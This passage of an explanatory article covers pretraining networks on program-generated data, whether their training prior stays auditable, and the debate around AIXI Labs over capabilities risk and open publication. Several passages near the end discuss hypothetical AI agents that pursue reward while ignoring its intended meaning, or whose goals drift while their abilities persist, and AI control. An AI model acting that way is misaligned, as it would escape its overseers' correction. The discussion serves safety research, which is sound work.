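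The difference was just as clear in tests of in-context learning. Each test gave the model several worked examples of a task and then a new case to complete. Once they had seen enough examples, the self-play models came close to 100% on reversing a string, following a stack of stored items and looking up entries in a dictionary. They also learned to find the largest or smallest of several numbers and to add two numbers, with totals wrapping round at 256. When adding, the model at first copied earlier bytes, then became less confident when this failed. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after about eight it got the first four as well. Models trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of learning any task. Those trained on random grammars did well only at the dictionary task.

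The team checked whether the generator kept improving by training new learners on programs saved from earlier and later stages of self-play and measuring the epiplexity of each collection. Epiplexity, which Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Researchers estimate it from the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss. Collections that included later programs had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them predicted real text, audio and images better.

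### General structure and facts about the world

It may seem odd that a network can get better at predicting English without ever reading any. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a network learns from ordinary data. Universal predictive structure consists of patterns that occur in data of many kinds, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Contingent information is specific to one world or one dataset, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of France. They add both to a standard formula for how loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of data:

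L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information in the training data, and D_u the amount of universal structure. A, B and C are constants. Training on more real text increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play increases only D_u, so putting more compute into the generator never shrinks the third term. The paper accepts this limit and does not present universal pretraining as a replacement for natural data.

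They also "cautiously" take the exponents to suggest a bolder conclusion, that universal structure accounts for an important part of what developers gain from more real data. Self-play improves only by adding universal structure, yet its loss falls about as fast as when networks train on real data.

Their formula allows another interpretation. When two terms shrink at different rates, the slower one eventually determines the overall rate. Suppose that on real text the term for contingent information has an exponent of 0.1 and the term for universal structure has one of 0.3. Researchers would then measure about 0.1, because the model learns facts more slowly than structure. A self-play run could also show an exponent of 0.1, but because its generator finds new structure slowly.

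A network can also learn contingent information from its context. For example, the first pages of a book contain much of the vocabulary used in the later ones. With a longer context, a network that knows only general patterns can make up for more of what it didn't learn in training.

### A source designed to resemble language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, took this much further, with a context of about a million bytes, or some 200,000 English words. Their Transformer has 295 million parameters and trained on 150 billion bytes of artificial data. Each training sequence comes from a new random system, rather than a UTM, with 8 to 32 connected nodes that each hold a number between −1 and 1. A node computes its next value from the values of a few others, with a little random noise. Some nodes update at every step and others only every second, fourth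 or eighth step, or less often, which produces patterns over longer distances. Eight of the nodes each supply one bit of the next byte, depending on whether their value is in the upper or lower half of the range.

The sequences look like nonsense, but their byte frequencies are similar to those of real languages, and the statistical dependence between bytes weakens with distance at a similar rate. This resemblance comes partly from tuning. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the training settings by how well the resulting networks predicted natural language, so some information about language reached the network through the design of its data.

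On Wikipedia articles in six languages, the network's loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. A predictor using only byte frequencies would score about 5 bits, roughly the level of the 1-million-parameter self-play learner on web text. The figures aren't directly comparable across languages, because a Chinese or Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich believe they are the first to show a network learning to predict natural language in this way. Bloem had already reported zero-shot results on Wikipedia in 2025, though with a context of 512 characters and a weaker baseline.

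They also compared the network with standard compression programs, which likewise adapt to a file as they read it. PPMd, the strongest of these on most files, predicts each byte from the bytes just before it. The table gives bits per byte on samples of about half a million bytes.

| Data | gzip | PPMd | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
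| Proteins | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

The network had the lowest loss on every type of data, usually 6% to 15% lower than PPMd's, although it had not been trained on any of them. The margin on DNA is less impressive than it looks, because a simple model that predicts each letter from the previous one scored 1.99.

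Tests on mathematical sequences show a limit of this kind of learning. The Rudin–Shapiro sequence follows a simple rule, although no two of its positions are correlated. After a million digits, the network predicted it almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.04 bits per digit. On the binary digits of π, its loss stayed at exactly 1 bit per digit, no better than guessing. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich comment that π is computable but that nothing in the earlier digits reveals the rule. Solomonoff induction would still soon predict nearly every digit, because a fairly short program prints them. The network therefore isn't a close approximation to Solomonoff induction, even though it does so well on text and music.

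### Searching for a better source

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model improve the data source. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a Python program that generates training data, and a small Transformer trains on the output. The team then fine-tunes a copy of the Transformer on a real dataset and measures its loss. If the loss is no higher than the lowest so far, they keep the new program and continue training the same Transformer on the next program's output. Otherwise they return both the program and the Transformer to their previous versions. A search tries ten programs, takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and costs about a dollar in language-model fees.

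To compare the final programs fairly, the team trained a new network with 0.69 million parameters for each one, using the same amount of training, and then trained each network for 10,000 steps on real data. The table gives the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the log-loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely bytes.

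| Artificial data used first | Encyclopedia articles | Short stories | Python files | Python functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 2.93 | 3.20 | 5.51 |
| From a program written by the researchers | 5.47 | 2.89 | 3.30 | 4.50 |
| From the program found by the search | 5.28 | 2.81 | 3.21 | 4.00 |

Training on artificial data improved results on the encyclopedia articles by 0.08 bits per byte but did not improve results on Python files. The advantage was largest early in fine-tuning and shrank from then on. A network without artificial data needed about 3,500 steps to match what the network trained on it achieved in 2,000, and about 12,000 to match what that network achieved in 10,000.

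The network learned fairly general skills from the artificial data. Programs that the search found for two kinds of planning puzzle worked as well on the four text and code datasets as programs found for those datasets. In another test, Gu and colleagues hid the puzzle examples from Claude and showed it only its earlier programs and their scores. The resulting programs contained no rules about planning, yet they helped the network solve about as many puzzles as programs written with the examples visible. The team concludes that testing each program on a trained network matters more than what the language model knows about the task.

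A smaller comparison on puzzles also included random programs from a universal prior. The network has to slide numbered tiles into order in the 8-puzzle, push boxes onto targets in Sokoban, and restack blocks in Blocksworld. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Artificial data used first | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
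| Random programs from a universal prior | 15.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
| From a program written by the researchers | 19.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| From the program found by the search | 23.7% | 7.3% | 13.7% |

Here the fixed prior multiplied the share of solved 8-puzzles by seven and did about as well as data from the program the researchers had written themselves. It had looked nearly worthless in the self-play comparison, where the tests allowed no training on the task. Random programs may prepare a network to learn quickly from examples even when they don't directly teach it to do anything. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three runs of a very small network. Such runs can vary a lot. The Blocksworld average of 13.7% comes from one run that solved 41% of the puzzles and two that solved none.

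### What this could be worth to AI developers

Companies train language models on tens of trillions of tokens, mostly from text written by people. Bloem suggests looking for other data because the supply of such text is limited and many writers and artists object to its use. A developer with a universal Turing machine and a good generator could produce as much training data as its computers allow, without asking anyone's permission. Bloem points out that the shortage of data currently holds back investment in ever larger models, and that it would no longer do so if computing power could replace data. He adds that replacing data this way may never become economical.

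So far the measured benefit is mostly faster learning. Cowsik and colleagues started ordinary training on real data from a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters. It needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million from random weights, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. The early advantage also shrank in Bloem's fine-tuned models and those of Gu and colleagues. Such an advantage is of little use to a developer with plenty of real data and time to train on all of it, but it is more useful where real data are scarce. When Gu and colleagues cut the number of encyclopedia articles from 10,000 to 2,000, the perplexity advantage over a network trained without artificial data grew from 0.27 to 0.41.

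It isn't clear how the benefit changes with network size. Gu and colleagues tested networks with 0.15 million, 0.69 million and 3.36 million parameters. Larger networks had a bigger lead at its peak, but it faded sooner. After 10,000 steps on real data, the lead in perplexity was 1.25 for the smallest network, 0.27 for the middle one and 0.20 for the largest. All three had the same amount of artificial data, so the largest had the least per parameter, and the team didn't test whether more artificial data would have preserved its lead. With three runs per size, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own.

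The most encouraging result at a larger scale comes from Michael Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Gu and colleagues. They first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on formal languages, which are artificial strings that follow strict rules such as matching brackets. The model then reached the same final loss on natural language with 33% fewer tokens than it would have needed without this step. This suggests that artificial data can still help models a thousand times larger than the networks in *PRECOCIAL*, but the data here was simpler and didn't come from a UTM, and commercial models are much larger still.

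None of the four teams added its artificial data to the training of a large language model. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich propose training on real text and artificial sequences together, and Gu and colleagues suggest mixing the two during fine-tuning, but both leave this for later. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note that even their best result on Wikipedia falls short of what modern language models achieve after training on trillions of tokens. Those models have learned general patterns as well as facts from their text, and they may already have learned most of what they could learn from random programs.

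It's also unclear whether the gains would remain after counting the compute used to train on generated data. The fine-tuning studies leave this compute out, on the grounds that many later projects can share one pretrained network. The self-play model saved 176 million tokens of audio after a run that could use up to 34 billion bytes of generated data. A company training its largest model can't start from the weights of a smaller network with a different shape, so it would have to train the full-size model on the generated data instead of sharing a pretrained one. To show a commercially important gain, researchers would have to train two large models with the same total compute and the same real text. One would use part of its compute on generated data, and the other would use all of it on the text, repeating the text if necessary.

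## Does more capable training keep the prior explicit?

Training on random programs from the simplest universal prior worked less well than training on the team's own data source in all three published comparisons. Developers who want a capable network will therefore change the source, and an auditor will need to know whether anyone can still write it down. A theorem in *Learning Universal Predictors* guarantees that a changed program distribution can still give a universal prior. But the theorem applies whether that distribution fits on one page or consists of a neural network's weights, so it doesn't show that the prior stays explicit.

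### What the theorem guarantees

Let Q be the rule for sampling programs, and Q(q) the probability that a sampled program begins with the string q. If Q replaces the coin tosses, the prior probability of a sequence x becomes

M_Q(x) = Σ Q(q), summed over every program q whose output starts with x

Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that some universal machine V, fed with ordinary coin tosses, gives every sequence exactly this probability. Q has to meet three conditions:

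1. A computer can calculate Q, and the probability of each string equals the total probability of its one-symbol extensions.
2. Every finite string has a probability above zero.
3. The probability of a string shrinks to zero as the string grows, so no single endless program has a positive probability.

The proof builds V by putting a decoder in front of the original machine. The decoder treats the coin tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and divides that interval among the programs in proportion to Q. Suppose each bit of a program is 1 with probability 3/4. Programs that begin with 0 then get the interval from 0 to 1/4, and programs that begin with 1 get the rest. If the first two tosses are 00, the number lies below 1/4 and the program's first bit is 0. Otherwise, the first bit is 1. The decoder splits each interval the same way for every later bit, and the original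 machine runs the resulting program. Fair tosses thus produce programs with exactly the frequencies in Q. A string of ten 1s takes about 4.2 tosses instead of ten, and a string of ten 0s takes 20.

The second condition keeps every program possible, and the third ensures that the decoder never runs out of tosses. The first condition matters too, as the rule Q(q) = 4^(−ℓ) shows. Under this rule, the one-symbol extensions of a string together have only half the string's probability. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that on fair coin tosses, where the right prediction is always 1/2, the rule gives the next symbol a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

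The theorem sets no limit on the length of V's description, and V contains Q. If Q is a neural network with 24 million weights of 16 bits each, V's decoder includes nearly 400 million bits of weights. The emulator that the proof uses to show that V can imitate other machines also includes these weights. The prior is still universal, but the constant in the guarantee could be far larger than the information in any sequence an auditor will test.

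A developer could keep a much better guarantee by drawing 1% of programs from the coin-toss prior and the rest from Q. Every sequence then has at least 1% of its original probability, so the ideal predictor's total log-loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, whatever Q is. An auditor still couldn't tell from this bound which continuation the mixture favours.

### A distribution that fits on one page

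Grau-Moya and colleagues tried one change of this kind. They sampled programs uniformly, kept those with interesting output, and fitted a table of the probability of each instruction given the previous two. Sampling from the table raised the share of interesting programs from 0.02% to 2.5%, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. The main part of the table has about 50 rows of seven probabilities.

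An auditor can work out a bias by hand from a table like this. Under uniform sampling, the program `+[.]`, which prints 1 forever, has a probability of 1 in 2,401. In the fitted table, its four instructions have probabilities of 0.19, 0.11, 0.28 and 0.01, so the program's probability is about 1 in 17,000, roughly seven times lower. The fitted probability is approximate because the published values have only two decimal places. The table also gives almost no weight to pairs such as `+-` that cancel out. Several of its entries round to 0.00, and the theorem applies only if their true values are above zero.

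The 137-fold figure describes the data, though, and is only weak evidence of what a network would learn from them. The team judged the new programs with the same filter that had selected the examples for the table, and it had not yet trained networks on the output. Nobody has shown how much a network improves when the distribution of programs it trains on is tuned but still readable.

### A generator that keeps changing

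In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, a second network takes the place of Q. Its training includes a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution g₀, which might seem to keep the source close to something simple. If the reward and the penalty were the only influences, the best generator would follow the formula for penalised reinforcement learning given earlier:

g(x) ∝ g₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

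An auditor can write down g₀, but the reward r(x) depends on millions of the learner's weights, both the current ones and those from halfway back through training. The formula is short only because the symbol r stands for this whole dependence, and r changes after every round.

The learner also trains on old programs and on altered copies of successful ones. Each copy is made by changing, adding or removing one instruction in a program from an archive, which sorts successful programs into up to 36 groups by length and loop depth. The team left the altered copies out of one part of the generator's update because the copies had no well-defined probability. So even someone with the generator's weights couldn't calculate the full training distribution without the archive from each round.

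The learner was therefore trained on a mixture that kept changing and had no short description. This also weakens the link between the training data and the network's predictions. The Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest log-loss when the source is fixed. If the source changes, the network may give more weight to recent rounds, and the theory doesn't predict how much more.

Developers could still log every program that generated training data. The longest self-play runs used 34 billion bytes of output, or about 8 million sequences of 4,096 bytes. At 100 bytes per program, the complete log would take less than a gigabyte. If developers also saved the random bytes that some programs read, an auditor could recreate every training sequence and count how often each kind of program appeared. Language-model developers can keep their training text too, but they can't attach to each document the process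 that produced it. With a program log, an auditor could see, for example, that `+[.++]` produced the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The self-play runs saved generated programs only once every 256 rounds, so we don't know exactly when the generator first wrote a program for Fibonacci numbers.

A log doesn't cover programs that the generator could have written but didn't. For those, an auditor needs the generator's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. With a checkpoint, the auditor can calculate the exact probability of any given program by multiplying the probabilities of its instructions. This works well for testing a specific suspicion, but it doesn't list everything the generator favours. To get the prior of a sequence, the auditor would still have to add up the probabilities of all the programs that output it.

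Freezing the generator removes some of these problems. The team did this for the collections it used to check the generator's progress, each of which held 4.19 million programs drawn evenly from 16 checkpoints, with no altered copies. New learners did better on the later collections, so at least some of the benefit remains when the source is fixed, although that source was still a set of neural networks.

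Gu and colleagues searched over Python programs instead. They point out that their search ends with one compact program that describes the data, whereas in self-play the generator's weights define the distribution. Each sequence is also tagged with the rule that produced it, so a reader can see how much each rule contributes. The final program works without the history of the search. New networks trained on its data alone did better than those trained on data from the researchers' handwritten program in 31 of 36 paired runs.

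This shows that an automatic search can improve a source while keeping it readable, at least for networks with 0.69 million parameters. The search had advantages that self-play lacks. It used a language model trained on human text to write the programs and real data to score them. Its programs also don't cover all computable patterns.

### Adding human text

Grau-Moya and colleagues believed that mixing UTM data with existing datasets could improve future models. If a share λ of the training sequences is human text, the best possible predictor follows

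P(x) = (1 − λ) M(x) + λ H(x)

M is the known prior over program outputs, and H is the distribution behind the text, which nobody can write down. A small λ does not keep the prior explicit on text, because the predictor reweights M and H by how well each explains the input. Suppose an English sentence takes 3 bits per byte to encode under H and 6 under M (invented figures). After 20 bytes, the evidence favours H by 60 bits. Even if only 1% of the training data was text, the odds are then about 2⁵³ to 1 that the input is text, so the prediction comes almost entirely from H. The known prior still governs inputs that look like program output, but someone auditing a chatbot mostly cares about its behaviour on language.

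Fine-tuning on text after training on programs removes M from the target altogether. The loss is then lowest when the network matches H, and the program distribution affects the result only through the starting weights. This effect would probably be largest on inputs that the text covers poorly. An auditor would be interested in those inputs, but no formula gives the size of the effect.

### An explicit prior that works in practice

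Researchers who predict values in tables have used explicit priors with much more success. A prior-fitted network trains on artificial datasets from a prior that its designers wrote. The best-known example, TabPFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the designers define the prior by specifying how to generate a task, and the network then learns to predict held-out values in one generated dataset after another. In use, it reads a real table as context and predicts the missing values in a single pass, with no change to its weights. The result approximates

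p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here D is the set of complete rows, x is a new row, y is the value to predict, and π is a possible source of the data. The network in effect averages over sources, weighting each by how well it explains the table, as Solomonoff induction averages over programs.

TabPFN's original prior relies mainly on structural causal models, which are random networks of variables where each depends on a few others. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), training used about 130 million datasets from such a prior and no real ones.

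In *TabPFN* (2025), Zhang, Tan and colleagues quote the model's developers, who claimed in *Nature* that it beats all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. In Zhang, Tan and colleagues' own tests, TabPFN without adjustment sometimes outperformed specialised statistical methods, including methods for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. It sometimes even beat LASSO, a standard form of linear regression, on data that met LASSO's assumptions. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a newer version, lists 98 published uses in healthcare and the life sciences, including early detection of pancreatic cancer. Such a list favours successes, so it is better evidence of adoption than of accuracy. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) still describes ensembles of decision trees as the dominant baseline for tabular prediction.

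It is also hard to tell how much of the success comes from the prior. *Shaping the Prior* notes that the second version of TabPFN changed both the prior and the architecture, so nobody can attribute its gains to the prior alone. No one had systematically removed parts of such a prior to see which matter.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich applied the same recipe to language, and their prior is just as explicit. A table of 12 settings, such as the number of nodes and the amount of noise, specifies the whole family of random systems that generate their training data. Because of the noise, every finite sequence of bytes has a positive probability, so an ideal prediction exists for any input. This isn't true of the finite UTM prior, which gives some inputs a probability of zero. They chose the training settings based on results on natural language, but an auditor can still read the chosen values.

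### What researchers have found inside these networks

TabPFN is a good test of how much an explicit prior helps, because researchers have studied the trained network for several years. The prior explains some of the network's behaviour. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* argues that TabPFN's confidence in its predictions depends closely on the designed prior, because training rewards the network for matching the uncertainty the prior implies.

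Other behaviour has surprised researchers who knew the prior. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) examined the network's inductive biases, tested it on two unusual tasks outside its training distribution, and described the behaviour observed as "either brilliant or baffling".

Two studies looked at the network's activations. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) trained probes, simple models that try to read a particular quantity from the activations. The probes found intermediate results of the calculation in linear form. They could also read the coefficients of the function behind a table in the dataset they were trained on, but not in another dataset. This suggests that the network doesn't encode coefficients the same way in every dataset. An auditor therefore couldn't train such a probe on artificial tables with known answers and rely on it for a real table.

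*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) found that these networks represent the frequencies in their input data, meaning how quickly the values rise and fall. This structure appeared even in a network whose training prior used decision trees and had no component built from waves, so reading the prior alone would have given little reason to look for it.

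*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of prior-fitted networks, concedes that they are harder to interpret than linear regression or random forests because they don't explicitly represent the hidden variables they reason about. It proposes using the known prior to make them easier to interpret. The designers know which hidden variables produced each artificial dataset, so they could train the network to report its estimate of those variables, or of each column's influence, along with its prediction.

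### Why tables are easier than text

Designers can write a useful prior by hand when the task is narrow. In the standard setting for TabPFN, the rows of a table are independent draws from one source, and the network only has to work out how one column depends on the others. The user's table contains the facts about a particular hospital or material, so the prior only needs to cover general kinds of relationship. Real tables also have missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns, and designers can add these to the generator, as they did for later versions of TabPFN.

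A general-purpose language model has to answer questions whose answers aren't in the prompt. Its designers would need to put history, medicine and the meanings of words into the generator, and a prior containing all that would no longer be short. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich partly avoid the problem by giving the network up to a million bytes of text when it is used, but it still doesn't match ordinary language models.

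Even for tables, researchers have reasons to add real data. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one project that got competitive results by training on a large collection of real datasets, and another that improved the second version of TabPFN by training it further on real data. A developer who added real data would gain accuracy but would no longer have a complete description of the training data's source.

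### How strong is the trade-off?

For general-purpose models, the conflict with human text looks hard to avoid, because the text contains facts that no short prior contains and its distribution has no written description. The evidence of a conflict within artificial data is much weaker. TabPFN and the language network of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich show that a designed prior can be both explicit and useful. On a universal machine, the evidence for a trade-off is the large gap between self-play and uniformly random programs. But the self-play source differed from the random one in three ways at once: it was tuned, it changed over time, and it was a neural network rather than a readable source.

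An experiment could separate these changes by training identical learners, with the same machine and the same amount of data, on four sources.

| Source of programs | Changes while the learner trains | What an auditor would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random programs | No | One line |
| A table fitted to programs from self-play | No | 6,859 probabilities |
| Saved checkpoints of the generator | No | The weights of several networks |
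| Live self-play | Yes | Every checkpoint and the archive |

The self-play machine has 19 tokens, so the table would hold 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 probabilities if each depends on the two tokens before it. The difference in log-loss between the last two sources would measure how much worse the results get when the source is held fixed, and the difference between the table and the checkpoints would measure how much worse they get when it is made readable. In the tests with 1 million parameters, live self-play beat random programs by 2.4 bits per byte on web text. If the fitted table recovered most of that gain, developers would give up little by using it.

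Researchers could repeat the test with longer contexts to see how performance depends on the size of the description. A table based on three previous tokens has about 130,000 entries, and one based on four has about 2.5 million, which is more than the number of weights in the generator it would replace. A table may also be the wrong format, since useful programs often need loops whose parts fit together over many instructions. Readable rules like those produced by Gu and colleagues' search might do better at the same length.

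A description's size is only a rough guide to how useful it is for an audit. A more direct test would be to have analysts use each description to predict how the trained network will continue unfamiliar openings, then compare their accuracy with that of analysts who have seen only samples of the training data.

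## How have researchers weighed the benefit against the risk?

Few researchers have published a view on whether UTM data does more for safety than for AI capabilities. Nobody seems to have published a safety assessment of the self-play paper since it came out in September 2026. Researchers have argued more about the wider study of Solomonoff induction and of AIXI, the ideal agent built on it. Much of that argument also applies to UTM data, but an experiment with UTM data always produces a trained network and a method for training more, whereas theorists can study AIXI without building anything.

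### The dispute over AIXI Labs

The most direct exchange followed the launch of AIXI Labs, a London non-profit, in July 2026. It aims to strengthen the technical case that artificial superintelligence would threaten human survival, and to develop safeguards grounded in theory. A job advertisement from AIXI Labs lists Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar as the core team. Hutter, who introduced AIXI in 2000, also co-wrote the capabilities paper "Learning Universal Predictors".

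A reader commenting on the announcement called the project "a bit precarious" and asked whether an AIXI variant that worked would turn out well. AIXI pursues only its reward, and the reader described such systems as sociopathic by construction. The reader also asked whether the organisation had a plan for discoveries that could make AI more capable.

A member of AIXI Labs answered that AIXI variants are theoretical constructs and approximations to AIXI are not part of the research agenda. The group makes safety arguments about ideal agents and tries to transfer them to agents based on language models. A commenter pointed out that any real system has to be an approximation, because it must choose actions in finite time. The member accepted this but said that the group would not advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would "if anything" advocate against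 it.

That commitment covers what the group recommends, not what readers do with its results. A method that makes an agent more cautious might be of little use to someone who wants a more powerful one. But a theory of how neural networks generalise, which the announcement lists among the group's aims, would be useful to anyone who trains them.

In another reply, the organisation conceded that the worry was "not entirely unfounded". It said some people would argue that researchers who had thought a lot about AIXI or related theory played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI, and it mentioned a startup, Q Labs, that wants to create AIXI. It still defended the work, arguing that engineers usually build a capability before theorists explain it, and that safety researchers need more theory to make claims about systems that don't exist yet. It added that the only alignment research truly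 free of such concerns is the kind that "does nothing useful at all".

Language models fit the claim that engineering comes first, since GPT-2 was about six years old when Wyeth tested how well it predicts UTM data. UTM training fits less well, because Solomonoff's theory came 60 years earlier, and *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* names Solomonoff induction as the inspiration for its search over programs. The theory suggested where to look for training data, but the team still used trial and error to find useful data, choosing its reward after trying several at small scale.

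The remark about useless research is probably right, but it applies equally to a project that helps safety a lot and capabilities a little and to one that does the reverse. It doesn't help a researcher or funder choose between them.

The reply's author had also come to think that coordination between people matters more than technical alignment, because without it even alignment techniques could become a weapon that threatens humanity. If researchers learned to set a network's inductive bias precisely, anyone with access to the method could choose the bias, including people with harmful aims. Neither the 2024 DeepMind paper nor the debate over UTM data has addressed this possibility.

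### Publishing when time may be short

AIXI Labs compares its long-term aims with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for years worked on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, but the two differ on publication. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its research private unless it explicitly chose to release a result. One reason was that work on how intelligence operates could also show people how to build more capable systems. MIRI also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first working out whether it would be safe to share.

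AIXI Labs is more optimistic about publishing openly, "largely because timelines appear unlikely to be long enough for this to accelerate capabilities". In other words, if superintelligence is close, developers will build it before they have time to use new theory.

But safety researchers also need time to use new theory. As an invented example, suppose developers take four years to turn a published theory into more capable systems, and safety researchers take two years to turn it into a working safeguard. If superintelligence arrives in one year, neither is ready and publication makes no difference. If it arrives in three years, only the safeguard is ready. If it arrives in six, both are. The argument for openness therefore holds only if safety researchers can use the same ideas faster than capabilities researchers, and a short timeline doesn't guarantee that.

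Developers may not need long. The 2024 preprint appeared in January, and 32 months later the self-play team published a more effective method based on a similar machine. That work was done at a small scale, and a commercial model would take longer. The announcement also says that the group's own safeguards could plausibly succeed only if timelines are slightly longer and alignment is easy, but longer timelines would give developers more time too.

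In the other half of its plan, the group hopes to show leading scientists that the dangers are real, which could support a pause in AI development if alignment proves very hard. This goal fits better with short timelines and open publication, because evidence can persuade people before anyone turns it into an engineering method.

Unlike MIRI, Wyeth puts most of his work online in unpolished form long before formal publication. He explains on his LessWrong profile that, as of mid-2025, he considered the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years high enough, though below 50%, that it was best to share safety-relevant research as fast as possible. On that estimate, developers would still more likely than not have several years to use what he shared. He has since become more convinced that AGI may arrive soon, partly because his earlier views about the limitations of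 language models led to poor predictions.

### What the theory could do for safety

Wyeth had made the case for the benefit in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, four months before the launch. He warns that his career gives him an incentive to judge the theory favourably. His main argument is about access, meaning what each approach to safety assumes people can see and change inside an AI system.

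Some approaches, such as debate, treat the system from outside. In debate, two strong systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and researchers try to design incentives that make the truth win. Wyeth thinks this approach has clear assumptions but offers little insight into what a system learns to do in new situations. Singular learning theory, at the other extreme, studies the fine structure of a network's training. He worries that it may be too detailed, because researchers who understood every step of training would still have to know which behaviour they wanted the network to generalise to.

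The AIXI approach lies between these, because it lets researchers examine an agent's predictions and goal without knowing how its predictive model works. Real systems don't yet allow all of this, but Wyeth thinks researchers should prepare for what future engineering might provide, such as an exposed predictive model or an agent trained to optimize only for short-term feedback.

A network with a known training prior would be a modest step in that direction. This is an inference from his argument, as his post doesn't propose training on UTM data. Researchers would learn something from the prior about both the predictions and the model behind them. But AIXI Labs says in its announcement that even with a perfect understanding of how networks generalise, people would still have to select the right generalisation.

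In reply to the objection that AIXI doesn't account for inner alignment, Wyeth also compares a system's goal with its abilities. Training rewards the system through several changes of circumstance, from the later stages of pretraining to learning on the job. Wyeth asks why, if the system's goal then changed on a certain date, its abilities wouldn't break on that date too. A network that generalises well enough to be dangerous may also generalise well enough to keep pursuing reward.

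This comparison between goals and abilities has a weak point. Accurate beliefs about the world are useful whatever a system wants, so a system whose goal had changed would still benefit from keeping its abilities. But no similar pressure keeps the original goal in place once rewards stop or change their meaning. Wyeth says he isn't convinced there is a problem, but adds that this doesn't mean people should proceed as if there were none. A commenter he had tagged noted that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, so the theory can at least express it.

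Wyeth concedes that the theory leads him to think less about alignment and more about control. Statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and he expects the constant factors they ignore to be large enough to ruin an attempt to give a system human values. He hopes instead for guarantees that hold despite those factors. He would prefer to aim for a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify what they want.

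A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement doubts that even this much would carry over. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods will come to resemble AIXI as they grow more powerful. The commenter accepts that theorists could define a series of agents that does so, but sees little reason to expect it of the systems that companies build. The commenter argues that AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce some desired behaviour and have no use for a system that ignores the signal's meaning. Developers now pretrain on human data and then give rewards over short episodes, which makes good behaviour easier to recognise. The commenter expects them to keep doing something like this because it works.

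The commenter also suggested a way to test the disagreement. Researchers could try to construct a series of increasingly capable agents, starting with one trained by something like today's methods. Each agent should be better than the last at working out what a person wants, until one suddenly behaves like AIXI and stops responding to the intended meaning of its rewards. If no realistic series ends that way, results about AIXI are less informative about the systems people will have to control.

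Networks trained only on UTM data predict sequences and receive no rewards, so this objection doesn't affect them directly. It matters once someone uses such a network as the starting point for an agent. The organisation's theoretical work may be more relevant to prediction. Ebtekar's LessWrong page lists a result, derived during Mikhail Mironov's fellowship in the summer of 2026, that contributes to a programme on how Solomonoff induction generalises when something new happens. An auditor would want to know how a trained network generalises in the same situation, but a theorem about the ideal predictor would apply to the network only to the extent that their predictions match.

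### Q Labs and the self-play grant

In his March post, Wyeth argues that machine-learning researchers value this theory. He notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended algorithmic information theory for understanding generalisation, that Shane Legg studied AIXI before co-founding DeepMind, and that Q Labs cites Solomonoff induction as its motivation. He also observes that machine-learning researchers who are enthusiastic about AIXI often become very successful, which he counts in the theory's favour. But their success has largely been in building more capable AI, so it also supports the worry about capabilities.

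It is weak evidence for either conclusion. Wyeth himself notes that people who ignored the theory are harder to think of, and many successful researchers never studied it. An early interest in AIXI also doesn't show that the theory contributed to what someone built later. Q Labs has a closer connection, but it works on getting more out of limited training data and doesn't train on UTM data. Its existence shows that the ideal can motivate capabilities research, but it doesn't show what random programs add to a network.

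The Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's long-term future, supported Kfir Dolev, one of the self-play paper's three lead authors. The paper's acknowledgement doesn't give the purpose of the grant, so it isn't evidence that the fund regarded self-play pretraining as safety research, or that it considered and accepted the capabilities risk.

AIXI Labs says its purpose is safety, and its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Even so, the name of a funder or programme is not enough to tell how a particular experiment will affect capabilities. Four considerations help to judge this. Nobody in these exchanges proposed them as a test, but they follow from the arguments and experiments already described.

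### Would someone else do the work anyway?

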